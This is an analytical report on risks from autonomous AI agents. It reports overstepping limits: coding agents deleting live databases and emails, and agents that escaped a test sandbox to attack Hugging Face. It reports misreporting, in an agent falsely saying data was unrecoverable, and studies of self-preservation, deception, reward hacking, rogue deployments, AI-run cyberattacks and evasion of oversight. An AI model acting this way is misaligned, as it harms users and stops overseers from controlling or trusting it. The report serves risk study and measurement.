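With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on one task, or as a single agent, therefore poorly predicted how its teams would behave.

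The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

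Making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, helped with most models. The most reliable fix combined this with a written safety specification. A group chat and reviews by other agents were not reliable. The teams may have needed an agent with more authority rather than more checks on each piece of work.

The sepsis result doesn't necessarily mean the teams malfunctioned, since missing more cases also saved money, one of the stated goals. Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's choice as the right one and tested only Claude models. Still, the result complicates the idea that shorter chains are safer. Dividing a long job among several agents may reduce the errors each one makes, but it can also leave no agent checking whether the whole thing works.

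### Four accidents

The table covers four accidents from 2025 and 2026. The users' own public accounts are the main source for the first three.

| What happened | Features present | A change that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: Replit's coding agent deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes | Autonomy, tool access, chain length, environmental reach | Giving the agent only a test copy of the database |
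| February 2026: an OpenClaw agent deleted emails in bulk after its user had told it to wait for approval | All five | Enforcing approval in the software instead of the instructions |
| February 2026: Claude Code deleted the live database of an online course platform, along with its automatic backups | Autonomy, tool access, chain length, environmental reach | Blocking the deletion of live systems at the cloud provider |
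| 2026: GPT-5.6 wiped a user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one | Autonomy, tool access, environmental reach | Running the agent in a sandbox |

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent several days building an application with Replit's agent when the agent deleted records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had clearly forbidden changes, but only in his instructions to the agent, which still had the same access to the database. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones.

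The email accident closely resembles the experiment by Ying and colleagues. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the harness summarised the conversation, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

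In the third case, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems based on a written description. The agent had created duplicate systems by mistake. While cleaning up, it ran a command that removed everything in an older description, including the live course platform. Grigorev had seen the plan and allowed it because it sounded logical. Amazon later recovered the data.

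All four agents had considerable autonomy, action tools and environmental reach, but this is weak evidence about whether the combination is unusually dangerous, because an agent without these features could hardly have deleted anything serious enough to be reported. Persistent memory doesn't seem to have caused any of the four accidents, though errors in memory are also harder to notice than a missing database.

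Estimating the risk would require a count of safe runs, which no public record gives. Suppose agents with all five features had caused 100 known accidents and agents with only three had caused 10. If each group had completed a million tasks, the five-feature agents would have ten times the accident rate of the three-feature agents. If the five-feature agents had completed 20 million tasks and the three-feature agents only one million, the five-feature agents would have half the accident rate.

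The known accidents are also an unusual sample, because they tend to be dramatic and happened to people with an audience or a reason to write about them. A wholesaler whose agent paid the wrong supplier might not notice, and if it did, it would probably correct the mistake privately.

Accident reports are more useful for finding weak safeguards. Each change in the table would have worked whether the agent had misunderstood, forgotten or ignored its instructions. But such fixes are easy to identify afterwards, and some don't suit every job. A sandbox would be little help to the wholesaler, whose agent has to make real payments.

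## Could the combination lead to catastrophe?

In the accidents so far, individual users and firms have mostly lost data, sometimes only temporarily. Agents could cause much larger harm in at least four ways: cyber operations that agents mostly run, many similar agents failing at once, people gradually handing over decisions they can no longer check, and an agent that resists correction. All four require a lot of autonomy and reach, but only the cyber operations and the resistant agent need all five features. The evidence is best for cyber operations because they are already happening, though none has come close to a catastrophe.

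### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. Definitions differ, for example on whether people could regain control afterwards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three degrees, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to stop.

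A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. The deleted databases and emails would fall in this category. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and its main example is human extinction. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on this scale, using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so the boundaries are rough.

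They focus on three conditions around a model, because researchers still understand little about how its abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. The deployment context is what an agent is for and where it works. Affordances are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and permissions are what it may do with them. For the wholesaler's payment agent, the deployment context is settling real invoices from the firm's main account, the bank-transfer tool is an affordance, and the $5,000 limit is a permission. These conditions cover autonomy, tool access and environmental reach fairly well, but chain length depends more on the model's ability.

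Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push agents into higher-stakes work with broader permissions. Society could then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could acquire, everything it needs to cause loss of control. Misalignment (the system pursues goals its developers didn't intend) or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger the loss of control. They think society will very likely face such a threat at some point.

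This conclusion depends on how often triggers occur. If the chance of a trigger is a constant 1% each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%, but at 0.1% a year it is under 10%. Stix and colleagues give no rate, and better safeguards could lower that rate over time. People might also contain a threat before it becomes a catastrophe.

### What each route needs

The levels in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

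| Route | Autonomy | Tool access | Chain length | Environmental reach | Persistent memory | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Medium to high | High | High | High | Medium | Bad intent, weak defences in many places |
| Many agents failing at once | High | Low to medium | Low | High in total | Low | A shared fault, no working fallback |
| Gradual handover | High in practice | Low | Medium | High, partly through people | Medium to high | Competitive pressure, lost human skills |
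| An agent that resists correction | High | High | High | High | High | Misaligned goals, ability to evade oversight |

In Anthropic's data on tool calls, people seem to avoid combining high autonomy with high reach. If that caution lasts, it reduces the risk from accidental failures and gradual handover. It protects much less against attackers, who have no reason to be careful with other people's systems.

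### Cyber operations run mostly by agents

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group connected Claude Code to widely available security tools through MCP. Its operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless in isolation.

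| Stage | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Exploring networks | Nearly all the work, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found and tested weaknesses, for 1 to 4 hours in one example | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack, in 2 to 10 minutes |
| Taking data | Extracted and sorted it, for 2 to 6 hours in one example | Approved what to take, in 5 to 20 minutes |
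| Keeping records | All the work | Used the records to resume or hand over operations |

Anthropic estimates that the agents carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of their requests. People still made most of the important decisions. The campaign combined all five features, as the agents worked for hours without direction, used many tools, accessed other organisations' systems and kept track of their progress across sessions over several days.

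The main weakness was Claude's inaccuracy. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which limited how much they could automate.

Other attackers soon worked in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports this approach among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one criminal operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. People generally still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic found no hacking done with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so these operations didn't depend on the best AI available.

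Attackers also need less expertise than before. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

During 2026, agents took over more of the steps that people still performed in cyberattacks, though it is unclear which attack was the first to run without human involvement. In July, the security firm Sysdig announced what it considered the first ransomware attack run entirely by an agent (The Next Web, *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack*, 2026), but it later clarified that a person had been involved at key stages (UC Today, *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*). In another campaign, the attacker sent one instruction and the agent then picked its own targets, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign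 on its own*, which draws on an analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

According to SiliconANGLE, Google said in September it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. Two months later, Google described such a system. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system went from finding a weakness to breaking in with nobody directing it, and that the apparent targets included French media and education websites.

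These attacks are serious, but most involved theft or extortion. A catastrophe would probably require attackers who want to cause physical damage or long outages, access to the systems that run essential services, and many successful attacks at once. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure operators (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Shutting down a power grid would still take much more than getting into an operator's network.

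Speed gives attackers an advantage. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown software flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, though it isn't clear how many involved AI. But automated attacks tend to leave obvious traces, and most of the attack programs that appeared after one software fix in October didn't work.

An attacker's agent can also do more damage than the attacker intends. In the ransomware case, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items but never saved the key, so paying the ransom could not have recovered them. A criminal who wants only money could cause permanent harm this way, and would have little reason to test the agent carefully first.

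### Many similar agents failing at once

Agents don't need to be very capable to cause widespread harm if enough of them fail together. Suppose 50,000 firms use invoice agents built on the same model, and an update makes them all treat new invoices as duplicates. This failure doesn't require long chains, persistent memory or bad intentions. Each firm might barely notice a missed payment, but a supplier whose customers all stop paying in the same week could run out of money.

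Ordinary software has already failed on a large scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The update needed only permission to install itself on many machines. Technicians repaired most of them within days, often by hand. Recovery would have been much harder if the fault had also sent out payments.

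Failures can also spread between systems that react to one another. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points, though much of the fall reversed within the hour. US regulators found that prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in one futures market. Agents that trade or move money in response to each other could cause similar falls, but a simple safeguard might stop such a fall.

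The main condition for catastrophe is a fault shared by many agents. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index relied on three model families, which makes such a fault easier to imagine. However, agents with the same model can have different tools, instructions and permissions, and their owners may not update them at the same time. Agents also behave inconsistently, so their random mistakes are less likely to coincide, but this offers little protection if an update makes the same wrong action likely in all of them.

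Nobody has published a count of the agents that hold payment or control permissions in the same financial or infrastructure network, and finance accounted for only a small share of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The mechanism is well established, but the number of agents able to cause such a failure is probably still small.

### Handing over decisions that people can't check

People can also give up control gradually. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in AI systems. The decisions then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee effectively.

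Memory can make an agent hard to replace. Suppose the agent that pays the wholesaler's suppliers does well for five years. The clerk leaves, nobody replaces the bookkeeper, and the agent's notes become the only record of what the firm has agreed with its suppliers. The owner could still switch the agent off, but the firm might then be unable to pay anyone correctly for weeks.

One firm in this position is not a catastrophe, but a government or a whole industry could end up in a similar position. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the possibility that this could happen faster. It cites a list of seven critical domains in which a government might hand power to AI to deal with a crisis and lose control of the domain as a result.

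This route needs fewer tools than the others. An agent that only gives advice can have great influence through officials who approve nearly everything it recommends. It doesn't need misaligned goals either, since an honest agent with a flawed model of the economy could give consistently bad advice.

People safely rely on many things they can't check in detail. Few passengers could check an autopilot's calculations, but pilots and engineers can see whether the plane is on course. The danger is greatest when the results are also hard to judge or appear too late to correct. Someone might notice a wrong payment within a month, but the faults in a bad infrastructure plan might not show for a decade.

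The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that competition may push organisations to reduce safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, such as limits on an agent's permissions. There are early signs of weaker checking. For example, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But users of Claude Code still make most of the decisions about what to do. These findings come mostly from programming, where results are easier to check than in government, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

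### An agent that resists correction

An agent that resists correction would keep pursuing its goal when people tried to stop or retrain it. To do this, it would need a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes, enough skill to evade oversight, and some way to continue its plan from one session to the next. A misaligned agent with little reach might be a nuisance. A powerful agent that accepted correction could still make serious errors, but people could stop it.

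Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the evidence for this route by reviewing 19 studies of eight properties that the literature links to loss of control. Three of the authors rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and was likely to apply outside the test. The table counts 25 assessments because some studies covered more than one property.

| Property | What it means | Assessments | Judgement |
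|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and acts independently | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Makes and maintains copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how it is rewarded | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
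| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and whether it is in a test | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to get what it wants | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

They judged loss of control as a whole to be "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability, and means that some evidence supports the concern but has important weaknesses. The grade is consistent with either a low or a high risk.

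No study scored well on whether its findings would apply in real use. Strategic deception had the most support, but most of the studies prompted the model to deceive or strongly guided it towards doing so. Both self-preservation studies used artificial crises, so the models might have been playing a role. The judgement on situational awareness was the least stable. It became "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring.

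The selection of studies probably makes the concern look better supported than it is, since Uuk and colleagues chose them partly for their influence and striking results attract more attention. However, the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the best time horizons have grown several-fold since then, so the evidence on agency in particular is out of date and probably understates the concern.

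The review also doesn't model how the properties act together, which is the most important gap for a question about combinations. Suppose a catastrophe required all eight properties and each had a 50% chance of appearing in a future model. The chance of all eight appearing would be 0.4% if the properties were independent, but 50% if they always appeared together. Better evidence on each property separately wouldn't show which figure was closer to the truth.

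METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that it was plausible these agents were both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people's knowledge. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going once people notice, so what METR found plausible is still far from a catastrophe.

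The other finding comes from an accident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with some safeguards disabled. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that a METR investigation found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised.

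OpenAI says its agents were trying to solve the test, though the phrase "went rogue" in Cameron's (2026) *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* could suggest that they were seeking freedom or power. Despite OpenAI's explanation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counts the incident as a case of two warning signs, unauthorised acquisition of resources and goal misgeneralisation.

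Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers can't responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. This accident came close to being such a test. It shows that agents can cross a boundary meant to contain them and do real harm outside it without anyone intending it, though it doesn't show that they would resist being shut down.

### Should anyone build highly autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose building fully autonomous agents, cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. People averted a disaster by checking the warning against other systems. If a fully autonomous system had controlled the response, nobody would have been able to question the warning.

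In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that agency is the main source of danger. An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Training by reward may also teach it to please or deceive people rather than do what they want. On this view, more capable agents are more dangerous unless developers find a way to give them the right goals.

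Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, with honest estimates of its uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own. It could help with research and check whether an agent's proposed actions are safe. But someone else could put a similar model in a loop with tools, and if Gwern is right about competition, someone probably would.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for doubting a catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around it and move slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They argue that an agent would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, so an agent that misunderstood its goals badly enough to be dangerous would probably fail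 in the minor jobs first.

They also favour safeguards that work even if a model has bad goals, such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs. They think a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, because harm depends on context it doesn't have, so the main defences against misuse should not depend on the model's judgement. The espionage campaign supports this point, since Claude received tasks that looked legitimate in isolation.

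The argument about slow adoption applies better to banks and hospitals than to attackers, who don't need a regulator's approval or a customer's trust. An attack that Google believes ran without people came about a year after a campaign in which people chose every target. Businesses have also adopted agents quickly, though mostly for work where mistakes are easy to fix.

A trial period also helps only if an agent behaves the same way in the trial as it does later, so evidence on situational awareness and deception matters a great deal to this dispute. If agents can't reliably tell when people are testing them, dangerous ones should usually reveal themselves in low-stakes work. A good record in minor jobs would be much less reassuring if agents can reliably detect tests and have a reason to hide their goals. The 2025 studies slightly favour the view that agents can't reliably detect tests,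 but they tested much weaker models.

In everyday cases, the two sides agree more than they appear to. Mitchell and colleagues accept agents that work within limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor want such limits. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sandbox could satisfy both. They differ more over an agent whose owner wants to remove the limits. Mitchell and colleagues think developers should refuse to build such an agent.

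## What should be measured?

The most informative number would be the share of agents' tasks that are high on several features at once. None of the public data described so far includes this figure, though a firm with good logs could calculate it for its own agents. Measures of single features are easier to collect, and they show which feature is changing.

### Measures for each feature

In this table, a deployer is a firm that runs agents in its own work.

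| Feature | Measure | How to compute it | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Share of sessions with automatic approval | Sessions in which no person has to approve actions, divided by all sessions | Makers of agent products, deployers | Treats a user who watches every step like one who has gone home |
| Autonomy | Longest unattended run | 99.9th percentile of the time between one human input and the next | Makers of agent products, deployers | Faster models shorten it and slow programs lengthen it |
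| Chain length | 80% time horizon | Task length at which a fitted curve gives 80% success | Evaluators such as METR | Covers mostly software tasks with clear instructions |
| Tool access | Action tools' share of use | Calls to action tools, divided by all tool calls | Model providers, deployers | Counts a mouse click and a bank transfer equally |
| Environmental reach | Share of tasks with an irreversible or high-stakes action | Tasks with at least one such action, divided by all tasks | Deployers | Depends on someone's judgement of what people can undo |
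| Persistent memory | Age of memories in use | Median time between writing an entry and retrieving it | Deployers, makers of memory software | An old entry may be right and a new one wrong |
| Persistent memory | Share of actions that memory changes | Rerun some tasks without memory and count the actions that differ | Deployers | Agents vary between runs anyway |

The 80% horizon is closer to what a firm would accept than the 50% horizon is. A 99% horizon would be better, but METR says that measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. An agent with a true success rate of 97% has about a 22% chance of completing 50 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score on 50 tasks wouldn't establish 99% reliability.

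Researchers without call records have to measure tool access by downloads instead. In Stein's data, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads from the main JavaScript registry, so one misclassified server could noticeably shift the share of action tools.

Reach is hard to measure from a tool list, but software can record what an agent touches. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a program that logs the files, commands and network addresses in each run. Its evaluation included tasks on which an agent had passed every test in all three runs, so a success rate would not have revealed any problems with them. Human assessors still found eight tasks with network access that nobody had requested. In other cases, the agent had worked out the answer from the material used to check it.

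The last measure in the table needs a correction for chance. Suppose 20% of the paying agent's actions change when it runs without memory, but 12% change between two runs with the same memory. Memory then accounts for very roughly 8 percentage points. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a similar comparison to isolate violations caused by memory. The method is therefore practical, at least on a sample of tasks and in a copy of the system where the agent can't send real payments.

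### Counting combinations

Separate averages can't show whether the same agents are gaining all five features, so someone has to count the combinations directly. Suppose the wholesaler's paying agent has six sessions, each with one payment that the firm can't easily recover. The wholesaler calls a session high on a feature if it meets the following thresholds:

- autonomy: no person approved any action
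- tool access: at least three different action tools
- chain length: at least 15 dependent actions
- environmental reach: a payment of at least $1,000
- persistent memory: an entry at least 30 days old

| Session | Approvals | Action tools | Dependent actions | Payment | Oldest memory used | Features high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 22 | $4,200 | 90 days | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 18 | $4,800 | 60 days | 4 |
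| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | $300 | None | 1 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 16 | $150 | 45 days | 4 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 5 | $2,600 | None | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 7 | $90 | 12 days | 1 |

Only session A is high on all five features, so the joint share is one in six, or 17%. Four of the six sessions are high on autonomy, and three are high on each of the other features. If the features were independent, the expected joint share would be 4/6 × (1/2)⁴, or about 4%. Six sessions are too few to conclude anything, but the same proportions in 6,000 sessions would be strong evidence that the features tend to occur together.

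The wholesaler could also weight the sessions by money. Session A accounts for 17% of the sessions but 35% of the $12,140 paid out.

Session B shows why it can be necessary to look at individual actions as well. A person approved one action in that session. If it was an email, the agent made a $4,800 payment, the riskiest step, without a check. Assuming that someone approved the payment in session E, the agent would then have paid 79% of the money without approval, compared with 39% if the approved action in session B was the payment, even though the number of approvals is the same.

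The joint share depends heavily on the thresholds. Lowering the payment threshold to $100 would make session D high on all five features and double the joint share. The wholesaler should therefore choose the thresholds before looking at the data, keep them the same each quarter, and ideally report results for two or three sets of thresholds. Otherwise it could produce a rise or fall in the joint share just by redefining "high".

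Measuring rare combinations also takes large samples. If one session in 1,000 is high on all five features, a random sample of 500 sessions has a 61% chance of containing none. It would be better to have a computer count every session and people check a sample of the results.

Another option is to draw each agent's profile on a radar chart, with one axis per feature. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) includes a sketch of one that compares ChatGPT with an image-analysis model on four dimensions. Such a chart is fine for describing one agent, but its area is a poor overall score because it depends on the order of the axes. With levels of 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 on five axes, the area is about 76% larger when the two high scores are next to each other than when they are apart.

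### Who can see what

Model providers such as Anthropic see requests from thousands of firms, but often can't link them into sessions. If the paying agent makes 20 requests to settle one invoice, Anthropic might see 20 unconnected events. It can judge whether each request looks risky, but it can't calculate the joint share in the table above. It also can't see whether the wholesaler's bookkeeper reviews the payments afterwards.

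Sampling by request also distorts the results by over-representing long tasks. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls per task and an email agent makes 4, and each completes 100 tasks. The coding agent does half of the tasks but makes 98% of the calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents long tasks like these.

Companies that make a complete agent product, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, can follow whole sessions. Deployers can too, and they also know what a payment was for and whether it was correct. But each deployer sees only its own agents. If 500 firms each have one agent that is high on all five features, nobody sees that there are 500 such agents.

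Many deployers may not have the records either. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, kept only a rolling window of recent logs and had no searchable history or way to trace an agent's path through a task. A deployer on such a platform couldn't compare this year's sessions with last year's unless it had saved the logs itself.

Public tool registries have the opposite strengths. Anyone can use them to study the whole industry, but they show which tools exist and how often people download them, not what agents do with them. Surveys can fill some of the gaps. One that Stein cites found that 68% of deployers typically allow no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. However, respondents may describe their rules more accurately than what they actually do.

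### The trial with UK financial authorities

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, has tested whether monitoring registries can give regulators early warning. The institute developed the monitoring with the Bank of England, as part of a project on how agents might affect the financial system. One concern was that agents might make more payments in cryptocurrency.

A language model read the description of each public MCP server and graded its ability to make payments:

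| Grade | What the server lets an agent do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Read invoices or payment histories |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example with cryptocurrency |

Human raters agreed with the model 83% of the time. Stein's 34-fold increase in payment servers comes from these grades.

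The main advantage of following the registries is speed. An unofficial server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. A regulator that followed the registries would have had several months to prepare.

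Stein recommends registries for early scanning and other methods for closer study:

| Method | Early warning? | Coverage of high-stakes use | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tool registries | Yes | Public tools only | Cheap, and easy to automate |
| Scraping news, job adverts and company websites | Yes | Public announcements only | Moderate |
| Interviews and surveys of regulated firms | No, often months or a year late | Good, if firms have to answer | Expensive |
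| Usage data from model and agent providers | Only once people use the agents | Partial | Cheap to automate, but needs the providers' consent |

The trial is promising, but a count of payment servers misses payments that an agent makes through an ordinary browser. As general tools become more popular, registries will reveal less about any particular industry. Stein suggests also tracking published skills, which describe how to use general tools for specific jobs.

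A rise in payment tools should lead to more specific questions. Stein proposes measuring agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated agents are in particular markets or hours, and how closely their actions move together. Banks and payment companies could supply some of this data, but only if they can tell which transactions come from agents.

### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

An agent identifier would let a website or bank see that it is dealing with an agent and who is responsible for it. Stein notes that an agent using a browser can be hard to distinguish from a person. Mohanty wants technical standards for identifying agents and for attributing each action to a person or legal entity, especially where several agents work together. Identifiers would help sort out honest mistakes, such as when an agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier needs to find out whose agent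 it was, but they would do little against criminals, who would leave them out or copy someone else's.

An activity log records what the agent did. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, it should contain:

- the prompts, and the documents that the agent retrieved, with their versions and sources
- each tool call, with fingerprints of its inputs and results
- each decision to allow or block an action
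- costs
- synchronised times, and a shared number that links the steps of one task

The fingerprints are hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a piece of data. If the wholesaler keeps an invoice outside the log, an auditor can still recalculate its hash to check that nobody has altered it.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has a common format for agents that records each model call or tool call as a timed step called a "span". *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system that uses this format to trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it. But each agent in that system writes its own log, so following a request from one agent to another means joining the logs afterwards. Passing the same tracking number along with the request would make this easier.

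Deployers don't need access to an agent's code to keep a log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording inside an agent from recording at its boundaries, such as at a gateway that every tool call passes through. The wholesaler could therefore log every request the agent makes to the bank, even if it bought the agent from another company. It would probably learn less about why the agent made each request than it would by recording inside the agent.

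An investigator needs more than a list of tool calls. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents and other materials on agents and found tools clearly present in 40 of them and monitoring or traces in 37. But a record that an agent called a service doesn't show who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result. For joint measures, a log should also record each approval and the date of each memory the agent used.

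Mohanty describes a proposal called AI Chain, in which each step produces a record linked to the previous one. In a typical design, each record includes the hash of the one before. If someone later changed the amount paid in the record for step 3, that record's hash would no longer match the copy stored in step 4. An investigator could trace a failure back through the chain, which might stop blame from falling automatically on whoever acted last.

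Mohanty says the idea is still in its infancy. Linked records can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and someone who controls the entire log could rewrite every record from the altered step onwards. The deployer could guard against such rewriting by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party.

Incident reports would add information about harm, which a log may not contain. Mohanty recommends a reporting mechanism to support risk assessment. To help researchers study combinations, each report would need to give the agent's level on all five features, and firms would also have to report how many tasks similar agents completed safely. Reporting near misses would help too, because serious accidents are rare. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without an accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At 300 invoices a month, the wholesaler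 would need ten months to reach 3,000 tasks.

### Privacy and cost

Detailed logs can contain customers' data, trade secrets and a minute-by-minute record of how employees work. A central collection of them would attract thieves and could become a tool for surveillance. These risks are a strong objection to sending complete logs to a regulator, but a much weaker one to keeping them at the firm, which usually has the underlying data anyway.

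A firm can calculate joint measures itself and share only the totals. But if it leaves out small groups to protect privacy, as Anthropic did, the totals won't show the rare uses that matter most for extreme risks. As a compromise, it could publish the number of sessions above each joint threshold without describing them, and let an approved auditor examine the details on the firm's premises.

A computer could recover an eight-digit account number from its hash by hashing all 100 million possible values and finding the match. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

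Letting users delete an agent's memories also conflicts with keeping a complete log. Mohanty argues that users should be able to see what an agent has retained, understand how it affects the agent's behaviour and delete specific entries. The user hasn't really deleted an entry if the log keeps a full copy, but without any record of the entry, nobody can investigate a bad payment that it caused. A log could keep the entry's number and dates and drop its content after a fixed period, though this would make later investigations somewhat harder.

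Storage is unlikely to be expensive for a small firm. At 20 steps per invoice, the paying agent produces 6,000 records a month, which would take up 60 megabytes at 10 kilobytes each. Reading them is the larger burden, since a person would need 100 hours at one minute per record. The wholesaler could instead review every session that is high on four or five features and a small random sample of the rest. Makers of agent products could build the calculation into them so that small firms wouldn't have to write their own.

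Testing takes more work. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs. METR doesn't evaluate every important model, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones.

### How measures fail

A benchmark becomes less useful as agents approach its ceiling, as happened with METR's task suite in the spring of 2026. Adding harder tasks can help, but it can also interrupt the trend line. When METR (2026) moved to its enlarged suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

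Test scores can also understate or overstate how well an agent will perform. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made one score understate the capability of leading agents by 50%. The same score did not reflect failures that would probably be catastrophic in real use. Evaluators should therefore read at least some of the logs before relying on a score, especially if it will be used to decide how much freedom an agent gets.

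Measures of everyday use should also include figures such as the 99.9th percentile, because averages hide extreme cases. But each percentile covers only one feature, and the longest runs may not be the ones with the most reach, so a joint count is still needed.

People may also change their behaviour to improve a measurement. If a regulator judged firms by the share of actions that a person approves, a firm could raise its score by asking for approval of trivial steps. Its staff would then click through more prompts, which would probably worsen the approval fatigue that Anthropic describes. A better check on whether staff are paying attention would be to occasionally insert a harmless test request that they should refuse.

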